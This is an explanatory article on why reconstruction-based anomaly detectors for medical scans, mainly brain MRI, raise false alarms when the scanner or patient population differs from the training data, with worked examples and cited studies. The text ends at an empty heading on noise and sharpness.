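# Why reconstruction-based anomaly detectors in medical imaging raise false alarms under scanner and demographic shift

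## How a reconstruction-based detector decides that a scan is abnormal

Anomaly detection in medical imaging means finding scans, or parts of scans, that differ from healthy anatomy. A reconstruction-based detector does this with a model trained only on scans of healthy people, so it needs no examples of tumours or other abnormalities. The model reconstructs each new scan, and the detector treats whatever is reconstructed poorly as abnormal.

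A model can rebuild a scan badly for reasons unrelated to disease. The scan may come from an unfamiliar machine, protocol or image-processing routine (a scanner shift), or the patient may differ from the people in the training set in age, sex, race or some other trait (a demographic shift). In either case, the detector may flag a healthy person as ill. *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI* (Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) covers 89 studies and describes robustness to differences in acquisition as a critical challenge for using such systems in practice. Most of the evidence on these false alarms comes from brain MRI and chest X-rays.

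### Why developers train on healthy scans only

The alternative is supervised learning. Experts outline the lesions on a large set of scans, and a network learns to draw the same outlines. Where the outlines exist, this works best. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 brain-imaging studies, including work on BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour scans. It reports that supervised models on BraTS now routinely score above 0.90 for overlap with the experts' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that no method trained only on healthy scans comes near that.

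But outlines are expensive because a specialist has to draw them voxel by voxel, and they vary from one specialist to another. A supervised model may also overlook diseases that are not in its training set, a limitation that is harder to fix with money. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MedIAnomaly*, a benchmark of thirty detection methods, that the United States alone has over 7,000 rare diseases. Together they affect more than 30 million people, but each affects fewer than 200,000, so collecting enough scans of every one is infeasible.

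Healthy scans are much easier to obtain. UK Biobank has scanned more than 50,000 people, and the smaller IXI collection holds scans of about 600 volunteers from three London hospitals. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025), the largest benchmark so far, includes about 461,000 image slices from almost 3,000 healthy people aged 6 to 89, taken on six scanners.

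The literature calls this approach "unsupervised", but someone still has to certify that the training scans are healthy. Behrendt and colleagues cite experiments in which even a small fraction of diseased scans in the training set severely degraded an autoencoder. The model also learns normal anatomy entirely from healthy volunteers, who are not typical of the general population. Mahé and colleagues note that UK Biobank participants are healthier and wealthier than average and that the Human Connectome Project's young-adult set stops at age 35.

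### What the numbers in a scan mean

A digital chest X-ray is a flat grid of pixels, each with a brightness value. An MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid whose cells are called voxels. Many detectors process an MRI scan one slice at a time, so the literature often uses "pixel" and "voxel" interchangeably.

MRI brightness has no fixed unit and depends on how the operator sets the machine, so the same brain can produce quite different pictures. On a T1-weighted image, fluid is dark and the boundary between grey and white matter is clear, which makes it good for showing anatomy. On a T2-weighted image, fluid is bright, and so is tissue swollen with water, which is why many lesions appear bright. FLAIR resembles T2 but suppresses the signal from the fluid around and inside the brain, so a bright lesion next to that fluid stands out. Multiple sclerosis plaques, for instance, are easiest to see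 on T2 and FLAIR. Of the studies that Behrendt and colleagues reviewed, 64% used T1 images, 38% used T2 and 38% used FLAIR, with some using several.

Scanners also differ in the strength of their magnets, called field strength and measured in tesla. Most hospital machines run at 1.5 or 3 tesla. A stronger magnet yields more signal and changes the contrast between tissues, so the numbers in the grid differ between the two machines even when the patient's brain hasn't changed.

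### From scan to verdict

Developers first bring all scans into a common form. Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020) used a typical procedure in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, an early comparison of methods. They aligned each brain to a standard atlas, removed the skull, divided brightness values by the scan's 98th percentile to bring them roughly between 0 and 1, and cut the volume into slices of 128 by 128 pixels.

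The next step is to train the model. In the simplest design, an autoencoder, one network (the encoder) compresses a slice into a short code, and a second network (the decoder) rebuilds the slice from it. In most of the models of Baur and colleagues, the code had 128 numbers, while the slice had 16,384 pixels. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt slices match the originals as closely as possible. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the networks can rebuild slices accurately only by relying on what healthy brains have in common.

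After training, the developers freeze the model and give it a new scan, x. It returns x̂, the pseudo-healthy reconstruction: ideally, the same patient's scan as it would look without disease. Subtracting one from the other gives the residual at each pixel or voxel:

r = |x − x̂|

The image of all these residuals is the anomaly map. Some detectors build the map from a different measure, such as a comparison of local structure. A raw map is noisy, so developers clean it up. Baur and colleagues removed the outer edge of the brain, where sharp boundaries leave large residuals even in healthy people, and smoothed the rest with a median filter. For multiple sclerosis, they also discarded every place where the scan was darker than its reconstruction, because these lesions are bright on FLAIR. This is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of the disease that the method was supposed to do without.

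The detector then flags every voxel whose residual exceeds a threshold τ, a number that the developers fix, ideally on separate validation scans:

r > τ

The error map shows where possible abnormalities are, but a hospital that screens patients also needs a decision about the whole scan. The detector therefore reduces the map to a single anomaly score, s(x), and calls the scan abnormal if s(x) exceeds a separate threshold for whole scans. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 149 studies, uses this as the general form of the decision for every kind of detector.

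There are several ways to condense the map. *Panda* (2026), a detector for pelvic MRI, takes the highest value anywhere in it, while *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026), for retinal scans, aggregates the highest-scoring patches. Taking the maximum can raise an alarm over a single badly rebuilt pixel. One could instead average over the whole image, but then thousands of well-rebuilt pixels can hide a small lesion.

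### A row of five pixels

An invented row of five pixels illustrates the calculation. Pixels 3 and 4 show a bright lesion, and the other three show healthy tissue. The model was trained only on healthy rows, so it reconstructs pixels 3 and 4 as healthy tissue.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 (lesion) | 4 (lesion) | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, x | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Reconstruction, x̂ | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
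| Residual, r | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Flagged at τ = 0.10 | no | no | yes | yes | no |

With τ at 0.10, the detector flags exactly the lesion. At 0.20 it misses the fainter half, and at 0.025 it flags the whole lesion but also pixel 2, where the model's reconstruction was only slightly off. The score for the whole row is 0.38 using the maximum error and 0.116 using the average.

The detector flags pixel 3 only because 0.90 is far from 0.52, so it would flag the pixel whether disease or something else caused the gap.

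### How different models produce the reconstruction

Detectors differ mainly in how the model produces the reconstruction x̂ from the scan x, since the steps after the subtraction are much the same. In every design, the model must copy the scan closely enough to get healthy tissue right, but not so closely that it also copies the lesion.

A plain autoencoder controls this only through the length of its code, and its reconstructions tend to be blurry. The variational autoencoder adds a constraint on the code itself. Its encoder outputs a range of plausible codes, in the form of a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the code. The model draws one code z from that range and decodes it. Training minimises

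L = ‖x − x̂‖₁ + λ · D_KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term adds up the absolute differences between the scan and its reconstruction, so it is smallest when the reconstruction is an exact copy. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to this scan, and p(z) is a fixed reference, usually the standard normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) departs from p(z). If p(z) is standard normal and q(z|x) is normal with mean μ and variance σ² for each number in the code, the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over those numbers. It is zero only if every μ is 0 and every σ² is 1. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first (Baur and colleagues used 1). A large λ pushes all healthy scans into one compact region of codes and makes the reconstructions more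 generic. As λ falls, the codes become less constrained and training depends mostly on how closely the reconstruction matches the scan.

Generative adversarial networks produce sharper images. A generator turns random codes into artificial scans, a discriminator learns to distinguish these from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. The generator cannot take a patient's scan as input, so AnoGAN, the pioneering model of this type, searched step by step for the code whose image came closest to the scan. That search was slow, so its successor, f-AnoGAN, added an encoder that finds the code in one pass. Training remains unstable, and the generator may produce only some of the variety found in healthy scans.

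Masking methods hide part of the scan and have the model fill the gap from its surroundings, so the model cannot copy a hidden lesion into its output. RIAD, one of the methods in the benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues, divides the image into squares, hides some of them in each round until the model has predicted them all, and repeats this with squares of different sizes. IterMask starts with a wide mask and shrinks it each round towards the areas that the model still predicts poorly.

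Diffusion models are the largest group in the review by Mahé and colleagues, with 11 of the 33 studies, ahead of plain and variational autoencoders (9 each) and adversarial networks (4). During training, random noise is added to healthy scans in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. At test time, the detector applies only some of these steps to the patient's scan and then removes the noise. Ideally, the noise hides the lesion but preserves the patient's overall anatomy, and the denoising fills the gap with healthy tissue. The right amount of noise is hard to choose because it depends on the size of the lesion. A variant called Disyre replaces the noise with artificial lesions of random shape, texture and brightness, which the network learns to remove.

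Mahé and colleagues found that results for tumours did not consistently improve as models became more complex, from autoencoders to diffusion models. However, the studies differ so much in their data and set-up that this comparison is rough.

Feature-based detectors compare the internal features of a neural network instead of pixels. These features are lists of numbers that describe the texture and shape of each small patch of the scan, and the network that produces them has often been trained on everyday photographs. PatchCore, a well-known example, stores the features of healthy patches in a memory bank and scores each new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* uses the same idea on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, so the resulting map is coarse and small lesions are easy to miss. Other detectors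 train a student network to reproduce a teacher network's features on healthy scans, then flag the places where the two networks' features differ.

The boundary between the two families is unclear because some models reconstruct features instead of pixels. Cai and colleagues classify these models as reconstruction-based, whereas Frotscher and colleagues classify them as feature-based.

Newer work extends the categories further. Liu and colleagues put detectors built on large pretrained models, including ones that link images with text, in a separate group. In *A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Myles, Baugh and colleagues (2026) infer which corruption of a healthy image most probably produced the scan. They derive the anomaly score from that corruption, and on brain MRI their method also estimates the intensity and shape of the abnormality.

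### How researchers measure success and false alarms

The Dice score measures how well the flagged region overlaps with the true lesion. It is twice the number of voxels the two share, divided by the sum of their sizes, and ranges from 0 to 1. In the row of five pixels, τ = 0.10 gives a Dice score of 1. At τ = 0.20, the detector flags one of the two lesion pixels, which gives 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. Across the studies of Mahé and colleagues, scores were mostly between 0.30 and 0.75. Large tumours were at the upper end, and the small lesions of multiple sclerosis were often below 0.30.

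AUROC is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so it does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A "case" can be a voxel, a slice or a whole patient, and values from different levels are not comparable. AUROC also depends heavily on the images. One variational autoencoder reached 0.79 per pixel on T2-weighted tumour scans and 0.58 on T1-weighted ones. Some test sets are easy. Cai and colleagues got 0.995 with a plain autoencoder on a collection of endoscopy images for which the published f-AnoGAN figure was 0.907.

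AUROC can make a detector look much better than it is when lesions are small. Suppose a brain scan has a million voxels, a thousand of them diseased, and the detector's threshold catches 800 of the diseased voxels while flagging 5% of the healthy ones. That 5% is almost 50,000 voxels, so fewer than 2% of the flagged voxels belong to a lesion. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, accounts for this. Precision is the share of flagged voxels that are diseased, recall is the share of diseased voxels that are flagged, and the curve plots both as the threshold changes. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of diseased voxels in the test set, here 0.001. Mahé and colleagues report an autoencoder with a pixel-level AUROC of 0.886 and an AUPRC of 0.203 on a set of multiple sclerosis scans.

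The most direct measure of false alarms is the false positive rate, which can be computed per voxel or per scan. The per-voxel rate is the share of healthy voxels that the detector flags. Frotscher and colleagues computed it on scans of healthy people, whom many evaluations leave out. The per-scan rate is the share of healthy scans that the detector calls abnormal. The two rates can differ greatly. In a healthy brain of a million voxels, a per-voxel rate of 0.5% means about 5,000 flagged voxels. If one flagged voxel is enough for an alarm, a detector with that rate in every brain will call every healthy scan abnormal.

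## Why unfamiliar scans and diseased scans get the same score

Flagging a pixel because the scan and its reconstruction differ there makes sense only if disease caused the difference. Developers of reconstruction-based detectors therefore rely, usually without writing it out, on an argument with four premises:

1. The model reconstructs healthy tissue well.
2. The model reconstructs diseased tissue badly, because it puts healthy tissue in its place.
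3. The size of the residual tracks disease, so a given residual means the same thing in every patient.
4. New patients resemble the training patients in everything except disease.

If all four premises hold, a large residual means disease. If the model copies a lesion into its reconstruction, the second premise fails and the detector misses the lesion. If any of the other three fails, healthy people can get high scores, which cause false alarms.

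### Errors in healthy tissue

No model reconstructs healthy tissue perfectly, especially at sharp edges, so developers smooth the residuals and trim the edge of the brain. The brain MRI detector in *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) also deletes flagged regions of fewer than seven voxels. This size limit worked because the lesions in that study were larger, but a detector for unknown diseases might have to find smaller ones.

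Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, worked out when reconstruction errors make it impossible to detect a lesion without also flagging healthy tissue. Suppose a lesion pixel has brightness x and would have had brightness h without disease. A model that removes the lesion but makes an error e returns h + e, so the residual is |x − h − e|. If the error at some healthy pixel is larger than this residual, every threshold low enough to catch the lesion also flags the healthy pixel. For example, with x = 0.55, h = 0.45 and e = 0.02, the lesion's residual is 0.08, which is smaller than the residual of a healthy edge pixel with an error of 0.12.

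One experiment used 800 T2-weighted brain scans of healthy young adults, with an artificial lesion, a disc of uniform brightness 20 pixels in radius, added to each test slice. In place of a trained model's reconstruction, it used the original slice without the disc, slightly blurred, so the lesion was always removed and the blur was the only flaw. Even a little blur sharply reduced average precision (a measure equivalent to AUPRC) for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6. The average brain pixel had a brightness of 0.446, so the detector could barely detect lesions about as bright as ordinary brain tissue. Few healthy pixels were brighter than 0.6, and discs above that level stood out.

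Texture made almost no difference. When the researchers randomly shuffled the pixels inside the disc, which destroys all anatomical structure, the detector did about as well as on a uniform disc with a brightness of 0.44. A pixel-by-pixel residual does not measure the pattern that a human reader would notice first.

### When the model copies the lesion

An obvious way to reduce reconstruction errors is to use a more accurate model. Meissen and colleagues tested this with autoencoders of several sizes and a VQ-VAE. A VQ-VAE stores an image as a grid of entries from a learned codebook and is known for sharp reconstructions. They first gave the models healthy slices and compared the reconstructions with slices containing the disc, so the disc was again certain to be missing from the reconstruction. The autoencoders with longer codes did slightly better.

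When the models then received slices that already contained the disc, as would happen in a hospital, the order reversed. The autoencoders with longer codes now did worse, and the VQ-VAE's performance fell the most, because the better a model was at reconstruction, the more of the disc it copied. Reducing errors in healthy tissue can therefore reduce false alarms but cause the model to miss more lesions.

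Some designs prevent copying by training the model on artificial damage, but their results then depend on the type of damage used. *IterMask3D* (2025), which extends the masking method IterMask to three dimensions, compares its method with a denoising autoencoder trained to remove bright noise. The test scans contained artefacts from metal implants, which appear mainly as dark gaps. In the example shown, the denoising autoencoder missed the dark gap entirely and raised a false alarm by flagging nearby bright areas, including normal brain tissue.

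### What the size of a residual measures

An experiment without any model casts doubt on whether residuals rise and fall with disease, even imperfectly. In *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) spread the brightness values of FLAIR scans evenly over the available range and flagged everything above a threshold. This reached Dice scores of 0.374 and 0.431 on two collections of multiple sclerosis scans, while the best trained models in the comparison reached 0.333 and 0.342. A much larger transformer model did slightly better than thresholding on tumours (0.759 against 0.738) but clearly worse on multiple sclerosis (0.465 against 0.613).

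The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the team copied the models' scores from earlier papers and could not match every processing step. But the trained models should have won easily if they had learned normal anatomy and used it. More likely, their residuals mostly measured brightness, and lesions on FLAIR happen to be bright. This suggests that such detectors will fail when abnormalities are not unusually bright. Alzheimer's disease shrinks parts of the brain, and the team argues that pixel-wise residuals cannot reliably detect this. On chest X-rays, abnormal areas can be about as bright as healthy ones, so residuals are less informative there too.

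There is a second difficulty, which concerns comparisons between patients. Many detectors score a scan by its summed squared residuals, R. *ARES* (2022), a general method for adjusting anomaly scores to each sample, starts from the assumption behind that choice. If the d pixel errors ε of a healthy scan follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then

−log P(ε) = (d/2) · log(2π) + R/2

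A high R then means the scan is improbable. But the formula uses the same error distribution for every healthy scan, and a model usually reconstructs some kinds of healthy scan better than others.

Suppose healthy young adults typically score 10, healthy older adults score 16, and early disease adds 4 in either group. A threshold of 15 flags the healthy older adults but misses the young adults with early disease, who score 14. Any threshold low enough to catch those young adults would also flag the healthy older adults.

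### Four contributions to one residual

The last premise, that new patients differ from the training patients only through disease, is the one that a change of scanner or population breaks directly. It helps to write the difference at each pixel informally as a sum:

x − x̂ ≈ lesion + scanner + anatomy + error

The lesion term covers changes caused by disease that the model did not reproduce. The scanner term covers unfamiliar contrast, sharpness or noise. The anatomy term covers harmless features of the patient that were rare or absent in the training set. The error term covers what the model gets wrong even on scans like its training data. The sum is only a rough guide because the terms interact. For example, unfamiliar contrast may cause the model to make errors it would otherwise avoid.

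The detector measures only the total residual, which is not enough to determine how much comes from disease, the scanner, anatomy and model error. A residual of 0.12 might consist of 0.10 from a lesion and 0.02 from model error, or of 0.08 from the scanner, 0.03 from anatomy and 0.01 from model error, with no disease. These contributions can also cancel. If a lesion brightens a pixel by 0.10 and the scanner darkens it by 0.08, the residual is 0.02 and the detector misses the lesion.

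When the residual is averaged over the whole scan, a slight scanner difference can raise the score more than a small lesion does. For example, in a slice with 10,000 brain pixels, a lesion that covers 100 pixels and leaves a residual of 0.40 in each adds 0.004 to the average. A scanner difference that leaves a residual of 0.01 in every pixel adds 0.01, more than twice as much.

### A test with healthy slices from another dataset

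In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) measured this confusion on real scans. They trained a variational autoencoder on T2-weighted scans of 653 healthy people from CamCAN, a Cambridge study of ageing, and tested it on slices from the tumour dataset BraTS, which come from different scanners with different settings. All BraTS patients have a brain tumour, so the "healthy" BraTS slices are those that the tumour does not reach. They scored each slice by its average residual per pixel.

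| Slices that the score had to separate | AUROC | AUROC after histogram matching |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy CamCAN from healthy BraTS | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Healthy CamCAN from BraTS with tumour | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Healthy slices of both datasets from BraTS with tumour | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Healthy CamCAN from CamCAN with artificial lesions | 0.87 | not tested |

Neither side of the first comparison contains a lesion, so a score that responded only to disease would give 0.5. The result was 0.51 when both sets of healthy slices came from CamCAN, but 0.84 when one set came from BraTS. Healthy slices from another dataset therefore stood out almost as clearly as CamCAN slices to which the team had added bright artificial lesions (0.87).

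The result for tumours is 0.92 when every healthy slice comes from CamCAN. It falls to 0.72 when healthy BraTS slices are included, because many of them score as high as slices with a tumour. A study that takes its healthy scans from one source and its diseased scans from another would report the inflated figure and attribute it to disease detection, even though some of the difference in scores is due to the source.

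The 0.84 may slightly overstate the effect of the scanner. A tumour can cause swelling or push tissue aside in neighbouring slices, so "healthy" BraTS slices are not the same as slices from healthy people. The experiment also covers only one type of model and one pair of datasets. AUROC does not measure the share of healthy slices the detector would flag in a hospital, because that depends on the threshold.

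Histogram matching, a common way to make scans more alike, barely helped. It adjusts a scan's brightness values so that each is as frequent as in a reference scan, here one from a randomly chosen CamCAN participant. This changes how many pixels have a given brightness, but it does not restore fine detail or remove a scanner's characteristic noise. Matching made more difference for T1-weighted BraTS scans, which look very different from the T2-weighted training data, but even then the AUROC for telling healthy slices apart only fell from 0.94 to 0.88. For outlining tumours on T2 scans, matching raised the Dice score from 0.31 to 0.34. Smoothing the residuals and trimming the edge of the brain did more, raising the score from 0.25 to 0.34 on the matched scans.

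Heer and colleagues also flipped the matched BraTS slices. Flipping them left to right, which leaves a nearly symmetrical brain looking much the same, hardly changed lesion detection (0.73). Flipping them upside down reduced it to 0.59, although this neither adds nor removes disease.

### Using the pattern of the residuals

The whole map of residuals contains more information than its average, and Heer and colleagues tried to use it. They expected a lesion to concentrate large residuals in a small area and a scanner difference to spread moderate residuals over the whole brain. Entropy measures this kind of spread. They rescaled the residuals r of each slice and computed

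H = −Σ r · log(r) / log(n)

where n is the number of brain pixels. If the rescaled residuals add up to 1, H equals 1 when all of them are the same and approaches 0 when a single pixel accounts for nearly everything. For four pixels with residuals of 0.25 each, H is 1. For 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.12.

Entropy separated healthy from tumour slices less well than the plain average, with an AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.72. The team did not explain why, but the earlier findings suggest a reason. Ordinary model errors cluster at edges, so healthy slices also contain concentrated residuals, while a large tumour spreads its residuals over a wide area. A tumour slice from an unfamiliar scanner has both concentrated and widespread residuals.

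Other scores did no better at finding tumours. The Kullback–Leibler term of the variational autoencoder, which measures how unusual a slice's code is, scored 0.47, about the same as guessing. Handwritten digits and pure noise scored as more normal than every brain slice. WAIC, which combines the likelihoods from several models and penalises disagreement between them, was the best score for recognising slices from another dataset but reached only 0.62 for tumours. It also picked out BraTS slices with a tumour (0.98) more readily than healthy BraTS slices (0.84), so using it to screen out unfamiliar scans would tend to remove the patients the detector is meant to find.

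### Patients who are rare but not out-of-distribution

BraTS slices differ from the training data as a whole, but scans of patients from an under-represented group may resemble some of it. If a few training scans come from people over 80, a new scan of an 85-year-old is unusual but still within the range the model has learned from. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) call a change in the proportions of such groups a subgroup shift, and show in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that methods examining one image at a time can overlook it.

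Their demonstration used handwritten digits and ODIN, a method that uses a classifier's confidence to detect out-of-distribution images. When they trained the classifier on every digit except 5, ODIN separated 5s from the other digits with an AUROC of 0.96. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar digits, it flagged 80% of the 5s. They then trained a classifier on all ten digits and tested it on 5s alone. The population had changed drastically, but each 5 was a familiar digit. The AUROC fell to 0.44, and ODIN flagged only 4% of the 5s.

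This experiment involved neither patients nor a reconstruction-based detector, so it cannot be used to estimate false alarms, but the distinction still applies. A model that has seen few people from a group may reconstruct their anatomy slightly worse, which would push more of their scans over the threshold without making any single scan look unusual. A check for out-of-distribution scans would then pass all of these scans to the detector, and the excess alarms would show up only when someone counted alarms by group.

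Comparing whole batches of images works better. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested this on a collection of 130,486 retinal photographs. They trained a network to tell images of the original population from images of a changed one. If the network can do this on new images, the populations differ. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, the method always detected a shift towards low-quality images or towards patients with additional illnesses. It detected a change in the proportion of women and men only 79% of the time, even with 30,000 training images.

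The difference between a rare group and an out-of-distribution one was gradual. Shifts towards ethnic groups with few patients in the original data were easier to detect than a shift towards the largest group. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently under-represented group begins to resemble out-of-distribution data.

### Whether any score can separate disease from shift

A better score than entropy may exist, but *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no score computed from a single image works against every kind of unfamiliar data. Let P be the distribution of familiar images. For practically any score, there is a different distribution Q such that a test based on the score flags the same share of images from Q as from P, so it does no better than guessing.

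A score reduces thousands of pixels to one number, so many different images share the same score. The proof uses this to construct Q, which keeps the distribution of scores but changes which images produce them. Suppose ten healthy images are equally probable and the score is an image's probability. A faulty machine that outputs only the first image produces the same scores as a working one.

This holds even if the developers know P perfectly. They therefore have to decide which departures from P they care about, although the result doesn't show that any real disease behaves like Q. Zhang and colleagues also proved that every test makes some errors if an image could have come from either distribution. This is a realistic worry in medicine because ordinary ageing and early dementia can both shrink the brain. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024)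 proved further impossibility theorems but found that the conditions for some of them may not hold in practice.

The brightness scale causes a related problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) examines methods that call a data point abnormal if its probability density is low. It shows that putting the data on a different scale can change the verdict, even when no information is added or lost. Suppose healthy pixels take all brightness values between 0 and 1 equally often, and someone squares every value. The density at each point is then divided by 2x, the slope of the squaring function at the original brightness x. Pixels that had brightness 0.1 now have a density of 5, and pixels that had brightness 0.9 have a density of 0.56, although both had a density of 1 before and the tissue is the same.

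Residuals similarly depend on the brightness scale. Squaring the brightness values widens the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 from 0.10 to 0.17, but narrows the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 from 0.10 to 0.03. MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so choosing a scale involves judging which differences matter.

Comparing features instead of pixels raises the problem of which features to compare. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined networks trained to classify photographs. Restricting the comparison to the features that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar dataset raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those features required examples from that dataset, and in one of their tests the features that suited one dataset made detection worse on others. To do the same, a hospital would need scans of the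 disease in advance.

### What the training scans have in common

In *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) argue that rarity is the wrong criterion for identifying out-of-distribution images. The Norwegian Lundehund is a rare breed, but a photograph of one still belongs in a collection of dog photographs. The paper proposes looking for invariants, properties that stay the same across the whole training set, and classing an image as out-of-distribution if it breaks them.

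In their formulation, f is a list of an image's features, and an invariant is a function g that equals 0 for every training image but not for all possible images. Real data are noisy, so g is only close to 0, and e denotes its average squared value on the training set. The score adds up all the invariants:

s²(f) = Σ gₖ(f)² / eₖ

Dividing by e makes a small departure count heavily if the training images hardly varied in that respect. When the functions are linear, s is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a dataset relative to the spread in each direction.

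Suppose all training scans come from one machine, so their noise level hardly varies (e = 1), while the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, varies a lot between people (e = 100). A noise level 5 units from the average then adds 25 to a new scan's score, while ventricles 20 units larger than average add only 4. If the training set had included many machines and e for noise had been 100, the same noise would have added only 0.25.

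Variety among the healthy training scans should therefore make a detector more tolerant of new scanners. For the same reason, a training set with many older people and large ventricles makes the score less sensitive to ventricles that disease has enlarged. The formula treats a property that stays constant across the training scans the same way whether it is technical or medical. In the team's own benchmark, the anomalies were corrupted images in two of the seven medical tests and diseased images in the other five. Their best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.77 on the medical tests, compared with 0.94 on defects in industrial products.

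Separating disease from shift thus requires an assumption, but developers can specify what the detector should ignore instead of describing disease. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) gives the example of a traffic-violation detector trained on data in which only men drive buses and only women drive taxis. It is likely to flag a woman who is driving a bus lawfully. The paper's method uses normal images labelled with the attribute to be ignored to train a network to produce features that carry no information about that attribute. It then scores a new image by the distance between its features and those of the nearest normal images.

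This requires no examples of anomalies, but Cohen and colleagues assume that the ignored attribute never affects whether an image is abnormal. That is plausible for the make of a scanner, as long as hospitals with different scanners do not also treat different kinds of patients. It is much less plausible for age, because ventricles that are a normal size at 80 can be a sign of disease at 40, and a detector that ignores age has to treat both patients alike.

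## How a change of scanner produces false alarms

An unfamiliar scanner changes several properties of an image at once, and each change produces its own pattern of residuals. Behrendt and colleagues list scanner model, field strength and imaging protocol among the differences that a detector can flag as disease. Some of these differences raise the residual across a whole type of tissue, while others raise it only along edges or around the rim of the brain.

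### When the brightness scale changes

MRI brightness has no unit, so developers rescale every scan before the model receives it. A common method is min–max scaling, which turns the darkest voxel into 0 and the brightest into 1:

scaled brightness = (brightness − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The result depends on only two voxels, the darkest and the brightest. Suppose that in every training scan the darkest voxel reads 0 and the brightest reads 1,000. A new scanner gives the same readings for all brain tissue, but one bright blood vessel reads 1,250.

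| Tissue (T1-weighted) | Raw brightness | Scaled, brightest voxel 1,000 | Scaled, brightest voxel 1,250 | Residual if the model restores the familiar value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White matter | 700 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Grey matter | 500 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Fluid | 150 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A model that restores white matter to 0.70 leaves a residual of 0.14 throughout the white matter, which makes up nearly half of the brain. The anomaly map looks like a faint copy of the scan because the residual is a fifth of the brightness the model restores. With a threshold of 0.10, the detector flags every white-matter voxel in a healthy person. The same change can hide disease. A bright white-matter lesion with a raw value of 875 now scales to 0.70, the value the model restores, so its residual is 0.

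The brightest voxel may lie in a vessel, in fat that skull removal missed, or in the lesion itself. If it lies in the lesion, dividing by its intensity makes all the healthy tissue darker on the rescaled scan. Dividing by the 98th percentile, as Baur and colleagues did, is safer because the brightest 2% of voxels can become brighter without changing the scale.

Better scaling does not solve the problem, though. Heer and colleagues rescaled the brightness values of each patient's brain to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and corrected gradual variations in brightness across the image. Healthy slices from the tumour dataset still stood out from familiar healthy slices, with the AUROC of 0.84 described earlier. The scaling may even cause part of that gap, because a large bright tumour raises the patient's mean, which lowers the rescaled brightness of healthy tissue in every slice.

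### When the contrast between tissues changes

A change of scale multiplies every voxel by the same number, so in principle dividing by that number reverses it. A change of contrast is harder to reverse because it affects each tissue differently.

A difference in field strength can cause false alarms by changing the contrast between tissues. Tissue takes longer to recover its magnetisation after each radio pulse in a stronger field, and the delay grows by different amounts in grey matter, white matter and fluid. Suppose white matter has an intensity of 0.70 on both scanners, but grey matter is 0.50 on the training scanner and 0.56 on the new one. A model that reproduces the training intensities leaves a residual of 0.06 throughout the grey matter and none in the white matter. The anomaly map then highlights the folds of the cortex, which could be mistaken for widespread cortical disease.

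Sequence settings have a similar effect. Operators choose how long the scanner waits between radio pulses and how soon it records the signal, so "T1-weighted" images from two hospitals can differ in the relative brightness of tissues. *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* simulates this by raising every brightness value to a power between 0.3 and 2. With a power of 2, white matter falls from 0.70 to 0.49, grey matter from 0.50 to 0.25 and fluid from 0.15 to 0.02. Grey matter now has the largest residual (0.25), whereas white matter had the largest when only the scale changed.

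The most extreme case is a switch to a different MRI sequence. Heer and colleagues trained their model on T2-weighted scans, where fluid is bright, and tested it on T1-weighted tumour scans, where fluid is dark. The Dice score for tumours was 0.10, compared with 0.31 on T2-weighted scans, and the per-pixel AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.51, which is about chance level. The mismatch probably doesn't account for the whole drop, since tumours are harder to see on T1-weighted scans anyway.

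### Noise and sharpness

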